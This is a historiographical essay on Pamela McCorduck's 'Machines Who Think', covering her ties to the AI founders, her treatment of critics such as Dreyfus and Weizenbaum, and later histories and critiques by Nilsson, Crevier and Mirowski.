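# Pamela McCorduck as a historian of artificial intelligence: her influence and her critics

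## How McCorduck came to write a history of AI, 1960–1979

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was a British-born American writer best known for *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early history of artificial intelligence (AI). AI is the effort to make computers do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. The publisher of her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, calls the 1979 book the first modern history of the subject. She drew on interviews with the field's founders, nearly all of whom were then in middle age and still at work, and several of whom were her friends. Many later histories give much the same account. Critics have objected that she told the story from the founders' side, and judging that objection requires knowing something about how she got her material.

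Her later books on AI include *The Fifth Generation* (1983), *The Universal Machine*, *The Rise of the Expert Company* and *Aaron's Code*. She wrote *The Fifth Generation* with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum about a Japanese state program to build computers that could reason with knowledge. In 2004 she reissued *Machines Who Think* with a 30,000-word afterword on the years since 1979, including an "AI winter" in which funding for AI and confidence in it fell.

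### Working ties

*This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019) is the fullest account of how McCorduck came to write the history. It quotes her journals from the 1970s at length, but she wrote the narrative around them some forty years later, and she had stayed close to many of the people in it.

In 1960 McCorduck was an English major at Berkeley who typed course outlines for the business school. Two new assistant professors there, Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, hired her to help with an anthology of research papers. Both had studied at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon University) in Pittsburgh under Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computing and would become one of the main figures in her history. Her job was to find the papers, scattered across small science and engineering libraries, and then to cut, paste and type. The anthology, *Computers and Thought* (1963),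 was in effect AI's first textbook.

The two editors wanted results rather than speculation, and they preferred programs that modeled human reasoning to what they called neural cybernetics. Cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines, was a forerunner of AI and for a time its rival. Researchers in its neural branch hoped to build networks of artificial nerve cells that would learn from scratch, but Feigenbaum and Feldman judged the results "barely discernible". When McCorduck began reading for her own history in 1973, she started with this anthology and then read Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Her first overview of the field therefore came from Simon and two of his students.

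Feigenbaum moved to Stanford and in 1965 asked McCorduck to be his assistant. He taught and ran the university's computation center, and his visitors had to go through her office, where they waited and talked. At Stanford she also came to know John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, and Raj Reddy, then a graduate student working on speech understanding. She left in 1966, studied writing at Columbia, and in 1969 married Joseph Traub, a computer scientist she had first met at Stanford. In 1971 Carnegie Mellon made Traub head of its computer science department. Reddy was there, as were Simon and Allen Newell, who had been research partners since the 1950s.

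McCorduck taught English at the University of Pittsburgh, though some biographical notes mistakenly place her at Carnegie Mellon. Her memoir and Carnegie Mellon's obituary, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021), are both clear on this. So she never worked for Carnegie Mellon, whose scientists fill so much of her book, but her husband ran their department.

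The ties soon became personal. Simon walked home past McCorduck's house and stopped for sherry almost every week. In 1976 he and McCorduck planned a monthly discussion group, which she named the Squirrel Hill Sages after their neighborhood. Six of its eight members were the Simons, the Newells, Traub and McCorduck. The group met for about two years, while she was writing the book. Newell was harder to win over. He was Traub's mentor and did not want to lose him to another university, and McCorduck disliked Pittsburgh and wanted to leave. By her account, Newell relaxed once she was working on the history and he saw she was a serious interviewer.

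### Making the book

McCorduck dates the idea for her history to July 1973, when she and Traub were spending the summer at Stanford. She had thought of writing a novel about the AI researchers she knew, then decided that a history would be easier because she could interview a few key people and splice the interviews together. Feigenbaum encouraged her. When she doubted that she could handle the science, he suggested that she focus less on detailed analysis than on "the genealogy of ideas and the personalities involved". This was sensible advice for a novelist, and it also pointed her toward what historians call internalist history, which explains a field by its members' ideas and leaves out funders, institutions and other disciplines.

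Feigenbaum then arranged a lunch for McCorduck with McCarthy, who told her that it was too early for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged. He still talked for nearly four hours and agreed to cooperate. The Carnegie Mellon group also agreed, she writes, "if only to keep me busy", so that she would not draw Traub away. In March 1975 she began interviewing Marvin Minsky and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the third of the large American centers.

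McCorduck needed money to travel and to have her interview tapes transcribed. The Office of Naval Research called the project interesting and promised to think about it. The National Science Foundation said much the same, and added that she was not a trained historian of science. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which had a program for joining the sciences and the humanities, turned her down at once. Then an anonymous donor gave her money. She suspected Newell or Reddy, but both denied it. She learned only after publication that the money had come from the private foundation of Ed Fredkin, then at MIT. Carnegie Mellon is sometimes credited with funding the book, but her account does not mention it as a funder. She says she could not have written the book without Fredkin's money. He was also one of the people she interviewed, but the money can hardly have shaped what she wrote about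 him, because she did not know it was his.

The archive record of her papers, reproduced by SNAC, an online index of archival collections, lists at least 34 interviewees. They include the four men she calls the founding fathers (McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon); J. C. Shaw, who programmed for Newell and Simon; Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; the British statistician I. J. Good; and Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic. The list also includes two of the field's best-known critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. The range is wide for a first history, though almost all of the interviewees had worked on machine intelligence themselves. According to Aupperlee, McCorduck gave the transcripts and related papers to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, the year before the book came out. Other historians have therefore been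 able to compare the interviews with the material she used from them.

McCorduck wrote the book for general readers and openly presented it as personal, with the subtitle *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*. She later recalled that she had been agnostic about AI when she began, because she could not judge the science, but she was in the company of the most intellectually exciting people she had ever met and "easily gave them the benefit of the doubt". She shared their optimism and took it for granted that more intelligence, like more virtue, was a good thing to pursue. By November 1974, according to her journal, she was willing at least to consider Simon's question of whether people should vote to let machines replace them. Her access did not guarantee approval, and when McCarthy later said in public that the existing histories of computing were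 not very good, she concluded that he had never liked hers.

### The story in fourteen chapters

The table of contents gives a short summary of every chapter. McCorduck begins Part I with attempts to create artificial intelligences before the twentieth century, in literature and in fact. The first chapter, "Brass for Brain", takes its title from Lord Kelvin's phrase for a machine that calculated tides. She then turns to the philosophers and psychologists who tried to define the mind, and the mathematicians who turned logic into rigorous mathematics. In her telling, they were held back by thinking in terms of energy in a closed system, a model borrowed from physics. Cybernetics replaced it with a model of information in an open system, and only then could anyone use the computer as a medium for intelligent behavior.

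The third chapter is about the computer itself. It centers on Alan Turing, the British logician who helped design one of the first computers, and contrasts him with John von Neumann, the American pioneer who, in her reading, held that computers would never be able to think. The fourth chapter covers efforts to match the on-off logic of the computer to the on-off firing of nerve cells, including Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theory and the Perceptron, an early learning machine made of artificial neurons. She credits cybernetics with the idea that made AI possible, but describes these attempts to equate the two as failures.

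Part II, "The Turning Point", opens with the Dartmouth workshop, held at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. Most accounts treat it as the founding of AI as a field. McCarthy and Minsky organized it, with Shannon as senior sponsor. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) notes that they usually get the credit for drafting the proposal of August 1955, and McCarthy for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The proposal rested on the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

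McCorduck argues that the workshop drew together assorted projects that shared some assumptions, and that it served as "a rite of tribal identification" that set patterns for later research and for personal relations. Her memoir gives good evidence for the social part of this claim. Newell and Simon, whom the organizers had invited as an afterthought, disliked the new name and preferred "complex information processing". In September 1956, when McCarthy proposed to report on the summer to a larger meeting of engineers, the two objected strenuously to having someone else present their work. After hard bargaining, McCarthy gave a general account and Newell described his work with Simon.

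Newell and Simon had a working program to protect, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with Shaw. According to McCorduck, no one else at Dartmouth had one. The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. A computer could in theory search for a proof by trying every permitted sequence of steps, but the number of sequences grows far too quickly. The Logic Theorist used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to follow only the likelier paths, often by working backward from the theorem to an axiom or a theorem it had already proved. It stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

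The best-known anecdote in the book concerns this program. In January 1956 Feigenbaum, then an undergraduate, heard Simon tell a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. When McCorduck repeated the line to Simon, he laughed and asked whether he had really said that. The program did not yet run on a computer. Simon had used his family to act out its parts, and Shaw still had to code it for a machine at the RAND Corporation, a California research organization with close ties to the military. The story depends on Feigenbaum's memory some two decades later.

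The sixth chapter describes how Newell and Simon interpreted their success. Their approach, symbol processing, treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. A symbol is any physical mark that stands for something else, and the system can be a brain or a computer as long as it can store, compare and change such marks. In 1976 they made the claim in its strongest form, that a physical symbol system has everything general intelligent action requires and that nothing without one can achieve it. Simon told McCorduck that researchers who built up from the neuron were going "from Z to Y" while he and Newell went from A to B. He said their approach suited them because they came from the behavioral sciences, economics and operations research, the mathematical study of military and business decisions that had grown out of the Second World War. In a generous summary of the chapter, McCorduck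 writes that Newell, Shaw and Simon set the tone for the next decade of research, and that their influence was so pervasive that people took their discoveries for granted. The part ends with a chapter on chess and checkers programs and why they made IBM nervous.

After two chapters on AI's opponents, McCorduck turns to the research of the 1960s and 1970s, including Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and programs for understanding language and visual scenes. One of the book's fourteen chapters covers applications, and its main example is DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had started at Stanford to help chemists. DENDRAL was a forerunner of the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to a narrow field.

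In the last part, McCorduck considers whether anyone can create artificial intelligence and, if so, whether anyone should, using Weizenbaum's objections as the main text for discussion. In the final chapter she appraises AI's central scientific claim, that symbols embodied in a physical system are a key to understanding the mind, as evolution was to understanding biology. The comparison came from Newell. McCorduck recalls that he made it in an interview for the book, saw her face light up, and told her, "You like that".

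### The frame story

McCorduck connected these chapters with the claim that AI continues an ancient human wish to make thinking beings. Homer gave the god Hephaestus mechanical attendants, medieval sages were said to own talking brass heads, and later stories told of the golem of Prague and Frankenstein's monster. She distinguished a Hellenic view, which welcomes such creations as Homer's gods did, from a Hebraic view, which regards them as sacrilege and which she traced to the commandment against graven images. She wrote on her web page for the 2004 edition that both views were still very much alive.

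This account of why AI arose goes further than saying that people had long told stories about robots. In the book she called AI "the scientific apotheosis of a veritable cultural tradition" and stated that it "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems". In her account, people were motivated by an old wish that the computer finally gave them the means to pursue. Her explanation gives little role to the practical problems of armies and businesses. Her most often quoted line, that AI began with a "wish to forge the gods", expresses the same thesis.

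There is plenty of evidence for the tradition but much less that it moved the people who built the first programs, and some of the contrary evidence comes from McCorduck herself. She acknowledged that the recorded aims of the nineteenth-century inventors were almost entirely practical. Charles Babbage, for example, wanted reliable tables for navigation and ballistics. In a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Pamela McCorduck*, the host asked whether the founders had felt the wish to forge the gods. "For those guys, I don't think so," she answered. She said Newell and Simon were psychologists who wanted to simulate parts of human intelligence, and Minsky "just thought it was a really cool thing to do". Newell had told her that neither Babbage nor Turing had influenced him and Simon. He had known little about Babbage's and Turing's work on thinking machines, he said, and it was simply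 obvious what needed doing.

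## Her treatment of AI's critics and the quarrel with Weizenbaum, 1979–1984

Three of the fourteen chapters in *Machines Who Think* deal with people who thought AI impossible or wrong. McCorduck was curious about why anyone would attack AI, and she was arguably too ready to explain these critics by their motives, which she often gave more attention than their arguments.

### Taube and Dreyfus

In the blunt chapter summaries on her contents pages, McCorduck writes that AI's critics "give the lie to the idea that science is a disinterested enterprise", and she promises some speculation about why the subject provokes people to extremes. She calls Mortimer Taube, an American specialist in information retrieval who had published *Computers and Common Sense* in 1961, "the first extremist". Taube argued that researchers were assuming, without having shown it, that thought and language are formal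 processes of the kind a machine can carry out. A moderate person could hold that view, and calling Taube an extremist does not answer it.

McCorduck devotes a chapter to Dreyfus as AI's "bitterest critic". He came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. RAND hired Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI program that Newell and Simon headed (Brey 2001). In his 1964 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus granted that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but he found no insight into intelligence itself in their work. When McCorduck interviewed him in 1976, he had been quarreling with two of her friends for more than ten years.

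*The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), a profile in Science 85, clearly explains Dreyfus's reasoning. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus held that people rely on a background of shared skills and practices to cope with the everyday world. Nobody consults that background as a list of rules, and he thought nobody could ever write it out as one. He argued that beginners at chess or flying follow rules, while experts see what the situation calls for. If he was right, symbol processing would do well on small closed tasks and fail when researchers tried to extend it to ordinary life.

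In her summary, McCorduck reports that Dreyfus examined the evidence and found it wanting, that a computer "walloped him at chess", and that researchers continue to meet his demands. She qualifies the last claim with "(Or do they?)". She presents him as committed to a view and finding only what he expects, then says the same of scientists committed to the opposite view. That is to her credit, since the scientists were her friends. But saying that both sides see what they expect doesn't tell the reader which side is right.

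Richard Greenblatt's chess program MacHack beat Dreyfus at MIT in 1967. Dreyfus had been writing about chess programs as though the latest development were a child's victory over an unfinished one in 1960, so his defeat showed that the programs had improved more than he knew. It has little bearing on his main argument, because chess is a closed world whose rules are complete before play begins.

McCorduck also questioned how her friends in AI had responded to Hubert Dreyfus. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes her as wondering why, if Dreyfus was so wrong-headed, the AI people had not made more effort to contradict him. They had answered his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, with only a few critical reviews.

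AI researchers had earlier tried harder to answer Dreyfus. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) is a long, angry memo from inside the MIT group. Papert thought Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong. He also pointed out that when one method of solving a problem failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could succeed. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and he never asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. These are real answers, but Papert marked the memo as a draft, not for distribution, so an outsider could fairly have supposed that nobody had an answer.

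According to Science 85, Simon used the word "garbage" when discussing this subject in *Machines Who Think*. The same profile describes many AI researchers moderating their position as programs that performed well in toy worlds failed to extend to the real one. Since then, much larger computers running systems that learn from examples have done many things that Dreyfus thought no computer would do. Papert was therefore right about capacity, and Dreyfus had a point about written rules. McCorduck asked a good question, but her diagnosis of Dreyfus was weaker.

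### Weizenbaum and the impartial computer

Weizenbaum objected to AI on moral grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that replied to typed remarks. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, and he had seen people treat ELIZA as though it understood them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he allowed that AI might be possible but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

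McCorduck answered this argument by saying that people whom human judges have treated badly, including women and minorities, might rather take their chances with a machine. Later writers often quote this as a preference for an "impartial computer". It is a reasonable reply, because she compared the machine with the judges people actually get rather than with the wise and compassionate judge Weizenbaum had in mind. But it depends on the computer being impartial, and a program that learns from past decisions can pick up their prejudices. She seems to have later accepted something like this view. In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of her memoir, she admits that she was wrong to imagine AI would be free of bigotry.

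McCorduck recalls writing in *Machines Who Think* that Weizenbaum's professional decline might be connected to his rise as the field's ethical critic. She says many of his colleagues believed this, and that someone told her in confidence about a piece of AI work Weizenbaum said he would have given his right arm to do. A secondhand remark from an unnamed source is weak evidence for a published claim about why he held his moral views, and his view about judges could still have been correct even if she was right about his career.

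Weizenbaum called her from West Berlin on November 9, 1979, about ten weeks after the first bound copy reached her, and complained for forty minutes. He said that she had misquoted and misunderstood him, and that it was fraudulent of her to present herself as neutral when she was a partisan. He pointed out that she had thanked Newell, Simon and Minsky for reading the manuscript. She replied that they had read it only for technical content. She did not tell him that each of the three had complained about different things. When he asked who had told her the story about his right arm, she refused to say.

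He was largely right about her partisanship, but "fraudulent" is too strong, because by her account she had admitted her sympathies in print. In March 1975, with most of the book still to write, she wrote in her journal, "I'm no longer a disinterested party". The founders' influence on the manuscript is harder to judge. In October 1977 Simon objected to her account of how the Dartmouth workshop had received his and Newell's ideas. She went over an early version of a Minsky paper with Simon, who conceded that the others had not seen those ideas as important at the time. The next day she revised the chapter and called Simon to check that he found her new explanation plausible. She could hold her ground against a founder on a point of fact, but the founders had a chance to dispute her draft before it went to press, and nothing in her account suggests that Dreyfus or Weizenbaum had the same chance.

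### The Fifth Generation and its reviewers

The quarrel became public with her next book on AI, *The Fifth Generation*, which she wrote with Feigenbaum. In 1982 he told her that Japan's trade ministry was backing a ten-year project to build computers for reasoning with knowledge, with researchers on loan from eight electronics companies. She writes that the Japanese had built the plan on Feigenbaum's principle that intelligent behavior comes from deep and specific knowledge, not from reasoning power alone. Feigenbaum was therefore reporting on a foreign government's project based on his own idea. Their agent sent the book proposal to sixteen publishers and held an auction. Several publishers planning to bid had earlier turned down *Machines Who Think*.

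Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books of October 27, 1983. He opened with its warning that intellectuals who ignored the computer would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". He blanked out the reference to the computer and suggested that Goebbels might have said it of National Socialism, or that other readers might think of Marx, Pinochet or Stalin. The comparison was unfair, because the passage is a rude prediction that some people will become irrelevant, and many harmless manifestos would invite the same comparisons if their subject were blanked out.

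The rest of the review is more substantial. Weizenbaum complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck sorted arguments against machine intelligence into four categories without naming anyone who held them or citing a source. The Dreyfus chapter in *Machines Who Think* had at least identified the critic it discussed. He also thought the book promoted Feigenbaum, who had helped found two companies that sold AI software. The authors wrote about each other in the third person, which let McCorduck describe Feigenbaum telling a skeptical audience at Carnegie Mellon to stop working on "toy problems" and the university later accepting his view. Weizenbaum invited readers to replace "Feigenbaum" with "I" and see whether they could keep from giggling.

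Weizenbaum objected most seriously to the military purpose. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted an American project on the scale of the moon landing. They quoted a Pentagon official who would fund one for a good defense application, but insisted that there were other compelling reasons. Weizenbaum said he found none in the forty pages that followed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck did write about weapons that could strike with great precision and computers taking over management of electronic warfare. Weizenbaum wrote that students joining AI laboratories should understand that their work would very probably serve such ends.

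He was also appalled by the "geriatric robot", which would bathe and feed old people and listen to the same stories again and again without getting bored. McCorduck had written the passage as comic relief. Feigenbaum had doubts about it and their editor cut it, but she put it back.

Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum continued the argument on the letters page on December 8. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing" and proposed substituting "reading and writing" in every passage he had quoted, since the written word had supported plenty of wickedness too. They said they had halted work on the robot to build him an expert system that could recognize "an obvious sendup". Weizenbaum had called Feigenbaum the principal author, which they denied, pointing out that F comes before M. Their letter is funny and deals well with the Goebbels comparison, but it does not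 mention the missing references, the unnamed opponents or the weapons.

Weizenbaum said so in his reply. He asked again for the sources and added that calling the robot a joke did not help. Someone could and would build such a machine, he wrote, and it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described. He also denied any long-standing feud, saying that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than two decades and that he had met McCorduck so seldom that he doubted he would recognize her on the street. He called it nonsense to say that computers produce information, because adding 2 and 5 to get 7 discards the original numbers. This charge was weak, because a result can be new to the person who asked for it, as the Logic Theorist's shorter proof was to Simon.

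McCorduck could respond differently to other critics. Ralph Gomory, IBM's head of research, told her politely at a party that she and Feigenbaum had been wrong about the company's hostility to AI, and invited her to visit its laboratory. After visiting, she revised the paperback.

McCarthy knew the technical ground best of the reviewers. In *Fifth Generation* (1984), written for the April issue of the magazine *Reason*, he expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines, which carry out many steps at once, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted that they could give computers common sense on schedule, because that would take scientific discoveries nobody could plan. When he visited the project, which then had about forty researchers, he asked who was working on common sense and learned that no one was. He also disliked the talk of a fight to the death between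 two national computer industries. His draft for *Reason* (1983) includes a private note that journalists like to hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death. In the same draft he called the authors "properly cautious" about the kind of American project they wanted, and warned against modeling it on the moon landing, which had depended on knowing the whole plan at the start.

The project turned out much as McCarthy had expected. In a 1993 evaluation that McCorduck reports, Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe of MIT found that the specialized machines reached their performance goals and that the project drew talented young researchers into the field. But it did little to advance knowledge-based systems, its leaders dropped the goals for natural language, and the hoped-for applications never appeared. Weizenbaum had predicted remarkable hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American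 designs, and dim prospects for machine understanding. He was right about machine understanding and nearly right about the hardware. Feigenbaum deserves some credit for helping to write the evaluation of a project he had promoted.

### What von Neumann wrote

Weizenbaum's charge about John von Neumann is the easiest of his charges to check. In 1979 McCorduck had contrasted von Neumann with Turing, saying von Neumann held that computers would never be able to "think". In *The Fifth Generation* she and Feigenbaum went further, claiming without a reference that his last published piece was "a long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence".

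Weizenbaum replied that he knew of no such document. Von Neumann's last published work was *The Computer and the Brain*, a set of lectures he left unfinished when he died in 1957. He described it as an approach to understanding the nervous system from a mathematician's point of view. He compares the size, speed and precision of nerve cells and computer components, and concludes that the brain gets reliable results from imprecise parts and that its internal language is probably quite unlike ordinary mathematics. One could use this to argue that the computers of the 1950s were a poor model of the brain, so Weizenbaum went too far in saying the book had nothing to do with the question. But von Neumann did not argue in the book that computers could never be intelligent.

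Weizenbaum also recalled that when people asked von Neumann whether computers could think, he usually answered that if they described precisely what they wanted the machine to do, someone could program it to do that. This is close to the conjecture behind the Dartmouth workshop. It leaves open whether people can describe everything they do that precisely, and Weizenbaum said he did not know what von Neumann thought about that. At least one historian has since objected to the 1979 version as well, arguing that von Neumann doubted only the aim of copying the human mind and was enthusiastic about machines that would extend it.

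The 1979 statement is therefore a disputable reading of von Neumann's opinions, and the 1983 statement is a mistake about a text. The authors neither named the book in their letter nor withdrew the claim.

### The critics in her memoir

McCorduck was no gentler on Dreyfus in 2019. She called his contributions to the debate "finally inconsequential" and said she had treated him respectfully in 1979 but told the truth, "which often made him look foolish". She had first met him at a panel in Berkeley, where she compared philosophers who denied that machines could think with nineteenth-century doctors who denied that women could. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. When she later interviewed him, he conceded that some of his answers were weak, though she did not say which ones.

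Before the enlarged 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck asked Dreyfus for permission to reprint the quotations from his book. He refused and talked of suing her for defamation, so the edition was published without them. As a result, its readers have less of Dreyfus's own wording to compare with her account of him.

Some of Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms were easy for McCorduck to answer. When she was promoting the new edition on a radio program, he called in, delighted that the best entrant in a race for driverless cars had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. She replied that science was often incremental, and the next year several cars finished. In a footnote, she quotes the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who suggested that his book's title would be more accurate if it were limited to rule-based systems without learning. She seems to enjoy this as a joke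 at his expense, but by quoting it she also concedes that he was right about the kind of AI at the center of her history.

Her treatment of John Searle is a useful check because she respected him. She told him she was disappointed that a challenge as substantial as his Chinese Room argument had not existed when she wrote her history. But she describes the argument as being about someone who translates Chinese into English by matching characters to words, and objects that translation needs knowledge of the world. The person in Searle's room knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without translating anything. Searle argues that even perfect answers would not show understanding, so better translation software does not address his argument.

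She also kept looking for the critics' motives. She wondered whether religion lay behind the physicist Arno Penzias's objections to AI, and repeated a similar suspicion about Roger Penrose, though she added that nobody knew. She suggested that Dreyfus was angry because AI had disappointed him.

McCorduck's account of Weizenbaum's 1983 review focuses on his motive. She lists Mussolini and Hitler among the villains in his opening paragraph, though he named neither, and says that the robot outraged him most. She leaves out the missing references and von Neumann. She now takes the robot seriously herself, describing a "nursebot" that researchers tried out in nursing homes some twenty years later. Of having one in her own old age, she writes, "Sign me up". Weizenbaum had told her that people would build such a robot, and they disagreed only about whether that was good.

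McCorduck and Weizenbaum met in Linz, Austria, in 1984. By her account, he began to talk about the Holocaust, and she reminded him that her husband had escaped Germany three years after Weizenbaum and had lost every aunt, uncle and cousin. Weizenbaum's face "crumpled", and all he could say was "Well". She took this as the collapse of the moral superiority he had claimed. Hers is the only account of the conversation, and she published it eleven years after he died.

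McCorduck makes one large concession, that Weizenbaum was prophetic about companies and governments using AI to track people, though she blames the people using it and not the technology. Opinion has since moved further toward him. By 2023, computer scientists as different as Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton were warning of serious harm from AI. His standing as a scientist has changed too. McCorduck repeats the verdict of Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, that Weizenbaum's research had "gone nowhere", and she credits the psychotherapist program, Doctor, to the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, treats Doctor as the best-known persona of Weizenbaum's ELIZA and ranks ELIZA among the most influential programs ever written.

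## What later histories share with hers and what Mirowski said she left out, 1993–2010

McCorduck's early critics complained about how she had treated them and their arguments. In 2003 Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics at Notre Dame, made a broader complaint in AI Magazine. He thought that she had misunderstood where AI came from and that most later historians had repeated her account.

Mirowski wrote that no other popular history of AI had been more successful than McCorduck's, and that the AI Topics website still listed it as its first source on the subject. He thought she had given later historians their timeline and their framing of AI as the continuation of an ancient wish to make thinking beings. The timeline began with isolated early attempts, which he thought she described with "bemused condescension", reached a turning point at the Dartmouth workshop, and continued with progress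 and occasional soul-searching.

He gave few examples of this influence. In his notes, he named one other serious popular history, by Daniel Crevier, and one textbook with the same story line, Nils Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998). He also listed six scholars who had written more academic accounts. Crevier's book and a longer history that Nilsson published in 2010 allow a better test of the influence.

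### What Crevier and Nilsson took from her

Crevier was an engineering professor at the University of Quebec and an AI entrepreneur. According to the Publishers Weekly review, his 1993 book *AI* is mainly a social history and cites the observations of Minsky, Simon and Newell. The publisher's summary of the book opens with ten young scientists meeting in the summer of 1956. McCorduck also treats that meeting as the turning point and writes about largely the same people. But Crevier did his own interviews, and the founders probably told him much the same story they had told her. Mirowski relies on Crevier for an admission by Newell, so Crevier clearly had material of his own.

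The story had also become tidier by then. The Dartmouth proposal called for ten participants. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a six-week rolling workshop with money from the Rockefeller Foundation.

Nilsson had worked in AI for fifty years, mostly at the Stanford Research Institute and Stanford University, and called himself an "insider", so he needed McCorduck less than most historians would. He still credits her openly. He calls *Machines Who Think* an "excellent history" and takes several recollections from it. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program at IBM, complained that the word "artificial" made the work sound phony. Feigenbaum remembered Simon announcing a thinking machine. Minsky said he had taken the Logic Theorist so calmly because he had already worked through a geometry-proving program by hand in about an hour. By the time Nilsson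 wrote, Samuel was dead and half a century had passed since the events, so her record of what these men said in the 1970s was probably better than anything he could still collect.

Nilsson relies on McCorduck most when he covers Dreyfus. He sets out Dreyfus's arguments himself but refers readers to her "excellent chapter" for the quarrel with AI scientists, saying she covers it well enough for him to concentrate on other things. This leaves that part of the history to McCorduck, who was a friend of Dreyfus's opponents.

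The ancient prehistory is weaker evidence of influence. Like McCorduck, Nilsson opens with Hephaestus's golden attendants, the golem and other imagined beings, and he writes that the quest for AI "begins with dreams". But he doesn't cite her for any of this. His notes cite translations of Homer and Ovid, a book by the historian George Dyson and several websites. He also includes items such as a robot knight that Leonardo da Vinci sketched around 1495. Anyone looking for early artificial beings would find most of these examples. Nilsson also claims less about the stories than McCorduck did. His next chapter covers the "clues" that researchers took from logic, biology, psychology, statistics and engineering, and he doesn't claim that an old wish explains why they followed them.

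Nilsson's account of Dartmouth partly differs from McCorduck's. He says three meetings launched the field: a session on learning machines in Los Angeles in 1955, the Dartmouth workshop, and a symposium at Teddington, England, in 1958. Of the four main papers at Los Angeles, one was about networks of neuron-like elements, two were about recognizing patterns in images, and one, by Newell, was about chess. But Nilsson repeats the usual view that Dartmouth was the official beginning and that McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were the "fathers" of AI. Later writers have tended to keep this simpler version. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, notes that people often credit Dartmouth as a pivotal event in the founding of AI, and cites Nilsson as the example.

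Nilsson makes Newell and Simon less central than McCorduck did. He counts the Logic Theorist among the most important contributions at Dartmouth, but he puts a chapter on pattern recognition and neural networks before the one on their programs. He credits Frank Rosenblatt, who built the Perceptron, with starting one of the main alternatives to symbol processing, whereas McCorduck had treated such work as a failure. Nilsson had joined a group working on learning machines in 1961 and wrote a book on the subject, and his career seems to have shaped his emphasis much as McCorduck's friendships shaped hers.

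Nilsson took anecdotes from McCorduck and left the account of the Dreyfus quarrel to her, but he could have got most of the rest from colleagues or his own memory. This supports a weaker claim than Mirowski's: McCorduck was an important source for later historians, but they might have told a similar story without her.

### Mirowski's rival account

Mirowski called McCorduck's history "very internalist" and thought Simon's views dominated it. He pointed to the central place she gave symbol processing, which he considered somewhat outdated by the later 1970s. He also pointed to her disdain for philosophers, her treatment of von Neumann and her choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event.

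Dartmouth is a weak example because Simon had disputed McCorduck's draft of that chapter and favored a different starting date. Nilsson quotes him dating heuristic problem solving by computer to December 15, 1955, when he simulated the Logic Theorist's first proof by hand. A history written to please Simon might well have started with that proof.

Mirowski was puzzled that McCorduck had ignored Simon's frequent remark that AI had developed alongside operations research. Simon wrote in 1987 that the history of AI went back "almost to the beginnings of operations research". He recalled that in the decade after 1955 people had applied the tools of both fields side by side to management problems, and that the fields had separated after about 1960. By Mirowski's count, McCorduck mentions operations research only twice, once in connection with Babbage and once in a passing reference to the society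 where Newell and Simon had presented their predictions about AI.

Simon's 1987 article appeared too late for her to use, but she had heard much the same from Shaw, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist, when she interviewed him on June 16, 1975. He told her that he had seen AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research" and of the well-specified problems that computers could then handle, and not as the threat that science fiction writers kept describing. Mirowski quoted this from the transcript and suggested that she let such remarks pass because they belonged to a different kind of history from the one she had planned.

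This is the best evidence in Mirowski's review. He slightly overstates it when he says that Shaw explicitly rejected the frame story, because Shaw was talking about a threat and McCorduck wrote about a wish. But Shaw's remark does contradict her statement that AI did not begin with practical problems. Shaw was one of the three men behind the program at the center of her history, and she left his explanation out. In 2019 she conceded that Newell and Simon had not felt a wish to forge the gods. Shaw had suggested as much 44 years earlier.

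Mirowski's own explanation starts with operations research in the mid-1950s, when its practitioners had had some successes but risked becoming a specialized service on a par with accounting. Newell and Simon, he says, wanted to reach the top of the organization, where generals and chief executives faced ill-structured problems and relied on intuition. They called for a new discipline to study how people solve such problems. On this account, AI appeared when it did partly because some people had become dissatisfied with operations research, and better computers alone would not have produced it.

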